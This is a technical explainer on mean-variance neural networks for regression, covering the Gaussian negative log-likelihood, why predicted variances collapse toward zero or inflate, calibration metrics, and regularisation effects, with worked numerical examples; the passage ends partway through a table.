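# Joint learning of mean and variance in neural networks, and the collapse of uncertainty estimates

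## How does a network learn to predict a value and its uncertainty together?

A mean-variance network is a neural network for regression, the task of predicting a number. For each input, it outputs a predicted value and a variance, which estimates how far the true value may lie from the prediction. Nix and Weigend (1994) introduced the design, and later methods for estimating uncertainty often use it as a component. A well-known weakness is that when both outputs learn from the same data, the variance often shrinks toward zero and the network becomes overconfident about new cases. Under other conditions, the variance grows far too large. Language models can also attach a confidence to their answers, which raises the similar question of whether that confidence still carries information about the answer's correctness.

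### Why one margin of error is not enough

Ordinary regression predicts one number per case. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, studied 26,362 apartment sales in Oslo from 2016 and 2017, with 17 recorded attributes per apartment, including size, floor and location. Valuation models usually have no data on the floor plan or the quality of the interior, and bidding also affects the price, so two apartments with identical data can sell for quite different sums.

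The simplest way to express uncertainty is to put the same margin around every prediction. For house prices, Hjort and colleagues explain that such a margin is too wide in some parts of a city and too narrow in others. Suppose that flats in one district usually sell within 100,000 kroner of the prediction and flats in another within 600,000, because the second district mixes renovated and run-down buildings. With a margin of 350,000 kroner everywhere, a bank that lends against these flats would overestimate the risk in the first district and underestimate it in the second.

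The price of a flat with recorded attributes x is y = m(x) + ε, where m(x) is the average price of flats with those attributes and ε is noise with mean zero and variance s²(x). The noise is constant, or homoscedastic, if s² is the same for every x, and input-dependent, or heteroscedastic, if s² changes with x. A mean-variance network outputs μ(x) and σ²(x), which estimate m(x) and s²(x).

### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

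A prediction can miss because the data are noisy, or because the model has the average wrong. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, use the standard names: aleatoric uncertainty for the noise, epistemic uncertainty for the model's ignorance, which enough data would remove. More sales records do nothing about the noise. (Recording the interiors would, though. What counts as noise depends on what the inputs leave out.)

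Heskes, in *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, wrote the split as an identity, which in the present notation reads

y − μ = (m − μ) + ε.

A confidence interval concerns m − μ, the distance between the fitted average and the true one. A prediction interval concerns all of y − μ, so it encloses the confidence interval. *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Dybowski and Roberts, 2001) gives the widths for a plain sample of N values with standard deviation s as proportional to s√(1/N) for the confidence interval and s√(1/N + 1) for the prediction interval. For 100 comparable flats with a standard deviation of 500,000 kroner, these quantities are 50,000 and about 502,000 kroner. With more data, the first would approach zero and the second would barely change.

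The predicted variance of a mean-variance network should capture only the noise, s²(x), but in practice it also includes the model's own error. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes it as absorbing all the remaining prediction error and treating it as noise in the data. In an early experiment, reported in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, Nix and Weigend trained a network to predict the next value in a recording of laser intensity. The known noise was rounding error of at most half a unit, yet the predicted standard deviations on new data ranged from 0.5 to 6.92. The larger ones were therefore almost entirely the model's own error, for example around sudden changes in the laser's oscillation. Nix and Weigend used them to identify where the model was poor.

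Such a map covers only the regions that the training data cover. Elsewhere the network has no errors to learn from, so σ² takes whatever value the fitted function happens to give. A small predicted variance for an unfamiliar kind of house is therefore weak evidence that the price estimate is good.

### One network or two

*Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) describes the original architecture as two sub-networks, one for the mean and one for the variance, that share only the input layer. The usual practice now, which takes less computation, is to add a second output to the last hidden layer of an ordinary regression network, so that the mean and variance are computed from the same learned features.

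*Learning Local Error Bars* partly separates the variance prediction from the mean prediction. The variance output has its own hidden layer, which receives both the raw inputs and the outputs of the hidden units used to predict the mean. Nix and Weigend found that a variance output without its own hidden layer gave worse results, because it could use only features already tailored to the mean. They thought complete separation was right only when the mean and variance functions have nothing in common.

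In an example from Jordahn and colleagues, one input, x₁, determines the average of y, and another, x₂, determines only its spread. For houses, x₂ might be some feature of a building that hardly affects the average price but makes individual prices vary widely. A network that has learned to predict the average does not need x₂ and may drop it from its later layers. If it does, a variance output attached to the last layer cannot use x₂ to predict the spread.

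In any architecture, the variance must be positive, but the network's raw output a can be any real number. Two transformations are commonly used to make it positive. The exponential sets σ² = exp(a), so the network in effect learns the logarithm of the variance. The softplus sets σ² = log(1 + exp(a)), which is close to a when a is large. A raw output of 10 becomes a variance of about 22,000 under the exponential and about 10 under the softplus. Under both, the variance can get arbitrarily close to zero, and Sluijterman and colleagues added a minimum of 10⁻⁶ in their experiments for numerical stability.

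### The loss

A data set of house sales contains prices, which serve as targets for μ. It contains no column of variances. Maximum likelihood gets around this by choosing the outputs under which the observed prices are most probable. For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the probability density of a target y is

p(y) = (1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)).

Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns the product into a sum:

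−log p(y) = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π.

The last term is a constant and doesn't affect training. The rest is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, or NLL, and training minimises its average over the data. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) describes the NLL as a weighted squared error plus a variance penalty. The squared error is divided by σ², so the network can shrink that term by predicting a larger variance. The penalty, ½ log σ², counteracts this by increasing with the variance. Without it, the loss would keep falling as σ² grew.

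If a flat sold for 200,000 kroner more than predicted, its residual r = y − μ is 2 in units of 100,000 kroner. The table gives the loss, computed with natural logarithms, and its slope with respect to σ² at three values of σ.

| σ | σ² | ½ log σ² | r²/(2σ²) | Loss | Slope in σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | −1.500 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1.193 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.386 | 0.125 | 1.511 | +0.023 |

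The loss is lowest at σ = 2, where σ² equals r². A standard deviation half as large as the residual gives a higher loss than one twice as large, and the slope that corrects it is more than sixty times as steep.

Both facts follow from the gradients, which Seitzer and colleagues give in this form (here for a single data point):

∂NLL/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ²

∂NLL/∂σ² = (σ² − r²)/(2σ⁴)

Training moves each output against its gradient. The gradient for the predicted variance σ² is zero exactly when σ² equals the squared residual r². If r² is larger than σ², the predicted variance rises, and if r² is smaller, it falls. The squared residual therefore serves as the training target for the variance, which the data does not include. Nix and Weigend observed that the variance update amounts to training a separate network with squared errors as its targets.

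The gradient for μ is the gradient from ordinary squared-error regression divided by σ², so cases with a small predicted variance have more influence on the mean. This helps when the variances are right, because precise observations should count for more than noisy ones. Nix and Weigend tested it on 1,000 artificial data points from a known curve with known input-dependent noise. On new points, the squared error as a share of the target's total variance was 0.593 when they trained the mean alone and 0.570 after joint training. The true curve scored 0.563, so joint training closed about three quarters of the gap. The weighting does harm when the predicted variance is large because the network has not learned the mean yet, which is why Nix and Weigend advised fitting the mean first.

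### Checking the uncertainty

Outside artificial data, the true variance is unknown. *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (2024) therefore tests its estimates on California house values by counting how many test prices fall inside the 90% and 95% prediction intervals. This tests calibration, the agreement between stated uncertainty and observed frequency. With Gaussian errors and correct variances, 68.3% of targets lie within one standard deviation of the mean and 95.4% within two. Nix and Weigend came close to these figures on new points from their artificial data, with 67.0% and 94.6%. For the laser network, two standard deviations covered 94.9% of the training targets but only 88.0% of the new ones.

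Correct overall coverage can hide errors in individual districts. Suppose a fixed margin meant to contain 90% of sales contains all of them in a calm district and 80% in a volatile district with as many sales. It contains 90% of sales across the city, but it is too wide for the calm district and too narrow for the volatile one. Hjort and colleagues therefore also measured coverage in each district.

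Discrimination is a separate quality that measures how well the uncertainty estimate ranks larger errors above smaller ones. In the artificial data, the predicted standard deviations had a correlation of 0.548 with the actual absolute errors, close to the 0.584 for the true standard deviations. No estimate of spread can rank single errors perfectly, because even in a volatile district some flats sell at almost exactly the predicted price.

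The same two qualities apply to answers that are either right or wrong. A system is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. It groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

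A hypothetical system answers 70 of 100 easier questions correctly and 60 of 100 harder ones. Three ways of stating its confidence would score as follows.

| Stated confidence (easier, harder) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60% | 0.100 | 0.555 | 0.245 |
| 65%, 65% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.228 |
| 70%, 60% | 0 | 0.555 | 0.225 |

ECE does not distinguish the honest statement in the last row from a flat 65%, which gives no information about any particular question. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it scores the overconfident first row the same as the last. Only the Brier score ranks the last row first. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

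### What unlimited data would give

The negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule too, for whole distributions instead of yes-or-no outcomes. In the Gaussian case one can check this directly. Fix an input x and imagine an endless supply of targets for it, with true mean m and true variance s². The average squared residual around a prediction μ is s² + (m − μ)², so the average loss is

½ log σ² + [s² + (m − μ)²]/(2σ²).

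This is smallest at μ = m for every value of σ², and the best variance is then σ² = s². The argument uses only the mean and variance of the targets, so it holds even if the noise is not Gaussian, although intervals computed from a Gaussian formula may then have the wrong coverage.

The formula also explains the laser result. If the mean is stuck at a wrong value, the variance that minimizes the loss is s² + (m − μ)², which is the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 300,000 kroner and the mean is off by 400,000, the loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation is 500,000.

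Given enough data and a network flexible enough to represent both functions, the loss is lowest at the true mean and variance. Sluijterman and colleagues cite the classical theory in support, which says that maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the true values and that no other consistent estimator has a lower variance in the limit. If a network with ample data still settles on a poor mean, the optimisation is at fault, as Seitzer and colleagues argue.

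In a real data set, most inputs occur only once, with a single price. The best variance for a single price is its squared residual from the fitted curve, but fitting has already pulled the curve toward that price. Variances fitted by maximum likelihood are therefore too small on average, as Dybowski and Roberts noted in 2001. For example, if we fit a single mean to the prices of two flats, it lands halfway between them, and the average squared residual is, in expectation, half the true variance. A neural network can fit its training data much more closely than a single mean can, so it can underestimate the variance by more.

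## Why does the predicted variance shrink toward zero?

Because the squared residual is the training target for the variance, the predicted variance shrinks as the network fits its data more closely. To see where this ends, substitute the best variance, σ² = r², into the NLL:

½ log r² + r²/(2r²) = log |r| + ½.

The log-variance term in the loss has no lower bound. When the predicted variance equals the squared residual, a residual of 1 gives a loss of 0.5, a residual of 0.1 gives −1.80, and a residual of 0.01 gives −4.11. Each further tenfold reduction in the residual lowers the loss by another 2.30. Squared error, by contrast, cannot fall below zero, so once a residual is down to 0.01, a perfect fit would lower the squared error by only 0.0001.

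The gradient for μ has size |r|/σ², which becomes 1/|r| when σ² = r². *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), a paper on regression with imbalanced data, derives this formula to explain why learning stalls at very large residuals. The formula also implies that the gradient grows as the residual shrinks. A smaller residual leads to a smaller variance, which increases the gradient for the mean, which reduces the residual further. Under squared error, the gradient instead shrinks in proportion to the residual.

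The loss can fall forever because the likelihood of a continuous target is a density. A Gaussian has density 1/(√(2π)σ) at its centre, which grows without limit as σ shrinks. (A classifier assigns probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so its likelihood is bounded.)

### One exactly fitted point is enough

Suppose the network fits one training target exactly and predicts a fixed positive variance at every other point, so the other points contribute a finite amount to the loss. At the fitted point, the residual r is zero, so the squared-error term vanishes for any variance and only ½ log σ² remains. This term falls without limit as σ² approaches zero. Maximum likelihood is therefore ill-posed, meaning that no setting of the network minimizes the loss.

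Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that this can happen even with a very simple mean function. If the targets are centred on zero, a flat prediction of zero still passes exactly through any target that equals zero. Their argument requires a variance function flexible enough to dip at a single input while staying almost unchanged at its neighbours. If the variance has to be the same everywhere, only a perfect fit to all the targets removes the lower bound.

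A second argument shows that no best solution exists if the network can adjust both outputs freely at each input. At such a solution, both gradients would have to be zero. The gradient for μ is zero only if the residual r is zero, and the gradient for σ² is zero only if σ² = r². The variance would therefore have to be zero, but a Gaussian with zero variance has no density. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for smooth functions, and also proves that the loss remains unbounded below if only one of the two functions has a smoothness penalty. Even with penalties on both, the paper's proof that a solution exists assumes a minimum variance. Some such assumption is necessary because a constant variance incurs no smoothness penalty, however small it is.

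A single training point that the network fits exactly is enough to leave the loss without a minimum, but it has little effect in practice. The smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format stores at full precision is about 10⁻³⁸, so the point's ½ log variance term can fall only to about −44. Averaged over 1,000 training points, that lowers the loss by 0.044. The predicted variances become useless across a whole data set only if the network fits many of its targets too closely.

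### The same problem in older models

Statisticians knew this problem from Gaussian mixtures, which describe a data set as a blend of Gaussian components, each with its own mean and variance. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) traces it to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1956 and Day in 1969. If one component is centred on a single observation and its variance shrinks toward zero, the density at that observation rises without limit, while a second, broad component keeps the density at all the other observations above zero. The likelihood is the product of these densities, so it goes to infinity. *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* proves that this can happen for every data set. In several dimensions it can happen even with the component means held fixed, if some covariances approach particular singular matrices.

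Biernacki and Chrétien showed in 2003 that the standard fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation, diverges extremely fast once it comes near such a solution. Maximum likelihood can still be useful for mixtures. Kiefer proved in 1978 that the likelihood also has a local maximum that converges to the true parameters as the amount of data grows. This maximum is hard to find in practice because a sample can have several local maxima, some of which have a high likelihood only because one component has shrunk onto a few observations.

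A mean-variance network assigns a separate variance to each input, so the variances at all training points can shrink together. In a mixture, not all components can collapse, because a broad one must cover the rest of the data.

Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, extended the result to generative neural networks. In a deep latent variable model, a network called the decoder turns a random code z into the mean and covariance of a Gaussian over the data, for example over the pixels of an image. The variational autoencoder is the best-known model of this kind. Mattei and Frellsen proved that the likelihood is unbounded even for a decoder with a single hidden unit. Their construction sets the mean to one training example for every code and gives each dimension the variance

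exp(α tanh(α wᵀz) − α),

where w is any fixed direction in the space of codes. As α grows, the variance tends to zero for codes on one side of a dividing plane and to 1 for codes on the other side. The first group produces an infinitely sharp peak at the chosen training example. The second keeps the density of the remaining data above zero, like the broad component in a mixture. The density of the whole model has a single peak, at one training example, so as a generator it is worthless. Mattei and Frellsen connect this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces too little variety.

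They also tested whether the problem arises in practice by training two models on the Frey Faces images, one with no constraint and another whose variances could not fall below 1/16. The unconstrained model's training objective, a lower bound on the log-likelihood, appeared to grow without bound while its performance on new images got worse.

Setting a minimum variance ξ restores a lower bound on the loss. In a regression network, each point then contributes at least ½ log ξ, which is −6.9 for the minimum of 10⁻⁶ that Sluijterman and colleagues used. But a bounded loss can still have its minimum at a bad solution. Wherever the mean fits a target exactly, the best permitted variance is ξ, so the predicted variance there is only as good as the choice of ξ. For the laser data, Nix and Weigend had a physical reason to set ξ to 0.25, which is the square of the largest possible rounding error.

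### How fast the variance falls

At a perfectly fitted point, the loss is ½ log v, where v = σ². Gradient flow is an idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If it acts directly on v, then

dv/dt = −1/(2v), so v² = v₀² − t.

The fall gets steeper as v shrinks, and v reaches exactly zero at time t = v₀². With an exponential output, v = exp(a), training acts on a instead. The loss is then simply a/2, so a falls at the constant rate ½, and

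v = v₀ exp(−t/2).

Starting from a variance of 1, the times are as follows.

| Training acts on | v = 0.1 | v = 0.01 | v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the variance v itself | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| the raw output a, with v = exp(a) | 4.6 | 9.2 | never |

The softplus behaves like the exponential when its output is near zero, because log(1 + exp(a)) is almost equal to exp(a) when a is very negative. With either of these usual output functions, the variance therefore declines exponentially once the residuals vanish, and each further factor of ten takes about as long as the last. Jordahn and colleagues describe the variances as shrinking at an accelerating rate, which is correct for the gradient with respect to σ² but not for the decline under these output functions. The variance never reaches zero, but it keeps shrinking as training continues.

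### Why training becomes unstable

The second derivative of the NLL with respect to μ is 1/σ², so the loss becomes more sharply curved around the target as the variance shrinks. A gradient step of size η changes the residual to

r_new = (1 − η/σ²) · r.

The residual shrinks only if the step size η is less than 2σ². Above this limit, each step overshoots the target by more than the previous error. With a step size of 0.01, the residual shrinks at a variance of 1 but grows at any variance below 0.005.

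The table shows plain gradient descent on a single target, with η = 0.01 and an exponential variance output. The residual starts at 0.01 and the variance at 0.001.

| Step | Residual | Variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | −3.4 |
| 1 | −0.09 | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.001 | 318 |
| 3 | −7.1 | 0.025 | 981 |
| 4 | −4.3 | 470 | 3.1 |

For two steps the variance hardly changes, while the residual grows about ninefold each time. The squared residual is then so much larger than the variance that the variance, which had been too small, jumps to 0.025 and then to 470, which is far too large. The updates to the mean are then tiny, so the prediction stays far from the target it had almost matched four steps earlier.

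In a real network, the outputs share weights across many data points and common optimisers rescale the steps, so the step-size limit is not exactly 2σ². Still, no fixed step size suits a curvature that grows without bound. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) describes joint training of mean and variance as known to be unstable, and compares two versions of a small network on a simple data set. One outputs μ and σ², and the other outputs the natural parameters of the Gaussian, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). The second version needed more gradient steps, but its training and validation losses were much more stable. The change affects only how training proceeds. Each mean and variance has the same loss as before, so the loss still has no lower bound.

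### Shrinkage without a perfect fit

The variance is already too small long before a model fits its data exactly. Linear regression shows by how much. Suppose that a linear model with p parameters is correct and that the n training targets have noise of constant variance s². One can picture the noise in the targets as having n independent directions, each with variance s². The fit absorbs the noise in p of these directions and leaves the other n − p in the residuals. The expected mean squared training residual is therefore

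s²(n − p)/n.

If the model uses a single variance for all inputs, the maximum-likelihood estimate of that variance is the mean squared training residual, as *Variational Variance* (2020) explains. So the fitted variance is on average (n − p)/n times the true variance. In the earlier example of one mean fitted to two flats, n = 2 and p = 1, so the fitted variance is on average half the true variance.

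On new data, the expected squared error is larger than the noise variance s², because the noise that the fit absorbed has distorted its parameters, which adds error on top of the noise in the new targets. If the inputs are Gaussian, the expected squared error is s²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)). With n = 100 and s² = 1, the two quantities compare as follows.

| Parameters p | Squared residual, training data | Squared error, new data | Ratio |
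|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.0 | 110 |

With 50 parameters, the model is far from interpolation because its residuals still contain half of the noise, but its fitted variance is only a quarter of the squared error on new data. With 90 parameters, the fitted variance is smaller than that error by a factor of 110. With 100 parameters, the residuals and the fitted variance are both zero.

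The classical correction in linear regression is to divide the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n. This recovers the noise variance, 1, in all three rows of the table. The corrected estimate still understates the error on new data, which also includes the error of the fitted mean. The correction doesn't carry over in this form to neural networks, because they often have more weights than data points, which makes n − p negative.

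### What it costs on new data

Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the network has fitted its training targets to within a squared residual of 0.01. It has learned a variance of 0.01 to match. On new data the expected squared residual is 2, of which 1 comes from the noise in the new target and 1 from the error of the mean. The expected NLL, without the constant, is

½ log 0.01 + 2/(2 × 0.01) = −2.3 + 100 = 97.7.

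With the right variance, 2, it would be

½ log 2 + 2/(2 × 2) = 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85.

On the training data the ranking is reversed, with a loss of −1.80 for the variance of 0.01 and 0.35 for the variance of 2. Training therefore selects the small variance, which lowers the training loss by about 2 but raises the loss on new data by about 97. The increase is much larger because shrinking the variance lowers the loss only logarithmically, while the penalty for an unexpected error grows in proportion to 1/σ².

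The network's 95% prediction intervals are also too narrow. They extend 0.196 to either side of the mean, while the typical error on new data is about 1.4. If the errors are Gaussian, such an interval contains about 11% of the targets.

### Why small variances carry over to new inputs

A fitted function usually varies gradually between its data points, so a new input that lies among training inputs with a predicted variance of 0.01 will typically get a variance near 0.01. The small residuals do not carry over to the new input, because training has pulled the mean toward the old targets and not toward the new one. A flat's attributes do not indicate whether its sale price was in the training set, so the network cannot predict a larger variance only for flats outside that set.

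Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, observed this pattern in networks that predict molecular energies. They trained mean-variance networks on 50,000 energies from a quantum chemistry method that needs less computation, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 energies from a more accurate one. During fine-tuning, calibration stayed stable on the training data, but the calibration error of the variance output rose about a hundredfold on new configurations that resembled it. On configurations less like the training data, the predicted variance fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error.

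Tolloso and colleagues consider it plausible that the predicted variance shrank along with the training residuals and was then also small for configurations where the errors had not shrunk. The stable calibration on the training data fits this account well. The experiment also shows that collapse can occur without noise. Both chemical methods always return the same energy for the same configuration, so the data contained no random noise, yet the predicted variance was still too small for the model's own errors.

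### Which conditions favour collapse

The predicted variance shrinks more when a model has more parameters relative to the amount of data. In the linear example, 50 parameters and 100 data points make the variance four times too small. With the same 50 parameters and 10,000 data points, the discrepancy is about 1%. Networks often have enough capacity to fit every training target, for example when a large pretrained network is fine-tuned on a small data set. Tolloso and colleagues chose the version of each network with the lowest NLL on validation data. For networks trained from scratch on the 5,000 accurate energies, that version came after 30 to 111 of 300 passes through the data. For pretrained networks, it came after one to three of 100 passes, even though fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times smaller.

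As training continues, the residuals shrink and the predicted variances shrink with them. Jordahn and colleagues found severe collapse in networks for molecules and face images, but much less in networks for two tabular data sets. They suspect that the tabular networks collapsed less because training stopped very early, before they interpolated the training data. The data and the type of network also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training time.

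Stopping training early can also leave the mean less accurate than it could have been. Jordahn and colleagues cite research on double descent, the finding that very large networks can keep improving their predictions on new data after fitting every training target. A network can therefore have both an accurate mean and a collapsed variance, and someone who monitors only the accuracy of the mean will not notice the collapse.

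The last condition is that both outputs learn from the same data. Nix and Weigend warned in 1994 that any overfitting of the mean could then make the network seriously underestimate the variance, so they split their data in half, fitted the mean on one half and first estimated the variance on the other. In their laser experiment, after the first phase of training, the squared error of the mean was 0.00125 of the target's variance on the training data and 0.0156 on new data. A variance fitted to the training residuals would therefore have been about twelve times too small.

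## When does the variance grow too large instead?

The predicted variance follows the squared residual up as well as down, so it grows large where the network has not yet learned the mean. The NLL divides each error in the mean by σ², so errors in that region then get little weight, and the mean there improves slowly or not at all. The result is variance inflation, in which the network treats learnable structure as noise.

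Suppose a network's errors are 0.02 on half of its training targets and 0.28 on the other half, and its predicted standard deviations match these errors. Under the NLL, the gradient for the mean is then 1/|r|, which is 50 for a target in the first half and 3.6 for one in the second, so the targets that already fit well get gradients 14 times larger. Under squared error the gradients would be 0.02 and 0.28, which is 14 times larger for the badly fitted targets. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* calls this effect of the NLL "optimization laziness".

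### A sine wave that joint training fails to fit

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a problem that should be easy. The targets follow y = 0.4 sin(2πx) plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the curve's amplitude is forty times the noise's standard deviation. After 10⁷ updates with the NLL, the network had still not learned the whole curve, and it predicted a large variance where the fit was poor. Training with squared error reached the best possible mean in 10⁵ updates.

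The bad fit has a higher loss than the true curve. A flat line through the sine wave leaves a residual variance of about 0.08, and with that variance the average loss is ½ log 0.08 + ½ = −0.76. The true curve with the true variance of 0.0001 has an average loss of −4.11. In collapse, by contrast, the bad solution has the lower training loss.

Seitzer and colleagues traced how training reaches the bad fit. The network first learns roughly the best straight line, and its variance grows to match the residuals. Errors above and below the line balance, so small changes to the line bring no improvement. The network starts to follow the curve at one end only after something breaks the symmetry, such as an outlier or the random choice of training points in each update. The variance there then drops, which gives those points more weight in training and the rest of the curve less.

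A second factor may be the features in the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its outputs. If these change almost linearly across a region, the network cannot bend its prediction there. Seitzer and colleagues measured how much the slope of the features varied around each input. During training, this variation increased in the parts of the curve that the network later fitted well and stayed low where the fit stayed poor. This is consistent with their account, but the measurement alone can't establish whether coarse features cause the poor fit or merely accompany it.

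They also describe the weighting as biased sampling. The NLL gradient for the mean is proportional to the gradient that squared error would give if the training points came from a different distribution, in which each point's probability is proportional to 1/σ². In the sine experiment, uniform sampling would give every point a probability of 10⁻³. For points in the badly fitted region, the effective probability fell to about 10⁻⁵. The example of the two halves leads to the same figure. With 1,000 points, half at σ = 0.02 and half at σ = 0.28, each badly fitted point has an effective probability of

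(1/0.28²) / (500/0.02² + 500/0.28²) ≈ 10⁻⁵.

A larger learning rate does not easily compensate, because the well-fitted region limits the step size to 2σ², which is 0.0002 at σ = 0.01. In a region where the variance is 0.08, a step of this size removes only 0.25% of the error (0.0002/0.08). Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, but a weight that affects both regions still gets a single step size.

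The failure persisted when Seitzer and colleagues varied the optimiser and its parameters. No setting brought the root-mean-square error below 0.1 within two million updates, although the best achievable value is 0.01. An error of 0.1 would result if the prediction were still flat over an eighth of the curve and perfect elsewhere. Larger networks and larger learning rates helped somewhat. Sluijterman and colleagues independently reproduced the result with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 10, and found that longer training did not fix the failure. A similar network trained with squared error again learned the curve.

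The noise level seems to matter a great deal. Seitzer and colleagues also trained on y = x sin(x) with noise that grows with x, and the plain NLL learned the mean. In that problem the variance of the curve is less than six times the variance of the noise around any given x, compared with 800 times in the failed experiment. This agrees with their analysis, in which progress stops when the noise in the well-fitted regions is far smaller than the errors elsewhere, or when well-fitted points greatly outnumber the others.

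### Hard cases and noisy cases

The down-weighting is useful where the variance reflects real noise. Seitzer and colleagues note that Kendall and Gal (2017) presented it as an advantage because it lets a network discount outliers. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on choosing which atmospheric data to label, describes the weaker pressure on the mean as a known challenge in "noise-dominated regions", although weaker pressure is partly desirable there. However, a hard case and a noisy case produce the same large squared residual, and the loss contains nothing else that distinguishes them.

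Seitzer and colleagues trained networks on ObjectSlide, where the task is to predict how an object in a simple one-dimensional environment will move after an action. The network trained with NLL fitted the easy cases very accurately but left a long tail of difficult ones with large errors and high predicted variance. On inspection, the difficult cases were the important ones, because they involved non-trivial physical interactions. The NLL network's root-mean-square error was 0.0192, against 0.0068 for a network trained with squared error. On a robot-arm task, Fetch-PickAndPlace, the errors were 0.00163 with NLL and 0.00103 with squared error, and under NLL the effective sampling probability of some training points was close to zero.

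They also compared the two losses on twelve standard data sets from the UCI repository. Squared error gave the most accurate mean, or one statistically indistinguishable from it, on all twelve, while the NLL did so on five. On Energy, the error was 2.25 with the NLL and 0.92 with squared error. On others, such as Power and the two wine data sets, the difference was negligible. These results are weaker evidence of inflation than the ObjectSlide result, because other things can also make the mean less accurate, including the choice of when to stop training.

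### Two groups, two minima

Sluijterman and colleagues offer a second explanation, that training settles in a poor local minimum of the loss. Their example has 100 points from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and 100 from a Gaussian with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The model fits a separate variance for each group but only one mean, μ, for both.

For any μ, the best variance for each group is its own variance plus the squared distance from its centre to μ. Substituting these into the NLL gives an average loss of

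¼ log[0.25 + (μ − 2)²] + ¼ log[0.01 + (μ − 5)²] + ½.

This has two minima with a ridge between them.

| | Shared mean | Predicted σ, group around 2 | Predicted σ, group around 5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minimum | 2.09 | 0.51 | 2.91 | 0.70 |
| Ridge | 3.42 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 0.93 |
| Second minimum | 5.00 | 3.04 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

At each minimum, the model fits one group closely and uses a standard deviation of about 3 to account for the distance to the other. If the variances adjust as quickly as the mean changes, training that starts with the mean below 3.42 ends at the first minimum, although the second has a much lower loss. Squared error has only one minimum, at 3.5, halfway between the groups.

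Sluijterman and colleagues acknowledge that this example is not a realistic picture of a neural network. A network that receives the group as an input could predict 2 for one group and 5 for the other, so the large variance here comes partly from a model that is too simple. In the sine experiment, by contrast, squared-error training showed that the network could represent the curve. The example is still relevant to neural networks because it shows that free variances can turn a loss with one minimum into one with several, so that the outcome depends on where training starts.

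Down-weighting alone would make progress slow, whereas a true local minimum would prevent it, however long one trains. The sine experiments do not clearly distinguish the two explanations, because a fit that improves very slowly over ten million updates looks much like one that has stopped. Both explanations support Nix and Weigend's advice to fit the mean first.

### When regularisation favours a flat mean

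Inflated variance can be an accident of training, but the training objective can also reward it when the objective includes regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated functions. Sluijterman and colleagues fitted four networks to y = x² with input-dependent noise, keeping the penalty on the mean fixed and weakening the penalty on the variance. With the strongest variance penalty, the predicted variance could not follow the noise. With a moderate one, the network learned both the mean and the variance. With a weaker one, it raised the variance on the right-hand side of the curve instead of learning the mean there, and with none it failed to learn the mean at all.

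Wong-Toi and colleagues mapped this behaviour systematically. Their model has one network for the mean, with weights θ, and another for the precision, 1/σ², with weights φ. It minimises

ρ · NLL + (1 − ρ) · [γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²].

The parameter ρ sets how much the data count relative to the penalties, so that ρ = 1 is pure maximum likelihood. The parameter γ divides the penalty between the two networks, with nearly all of it on the mean when γ is near 1 and nearly all of it on the precision when γ is near 0. Both parameters lie between 0 and 1, so a square covers every combination of penalties. Wong-Toi and colleagues divide this square into five regions and call the map a phase diagram, by analogy with physicists' diagrams for ice, water and steam.

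| Region | Regularisation | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_I | So strong that the data hardly count | Flat | Constant |
| U_II | Strong on the mean | Flat | Adapts to the residuals around the flat line |
| O_I | Weak overall, or very weak on the mean | Passes through the training targets | Close to zero |
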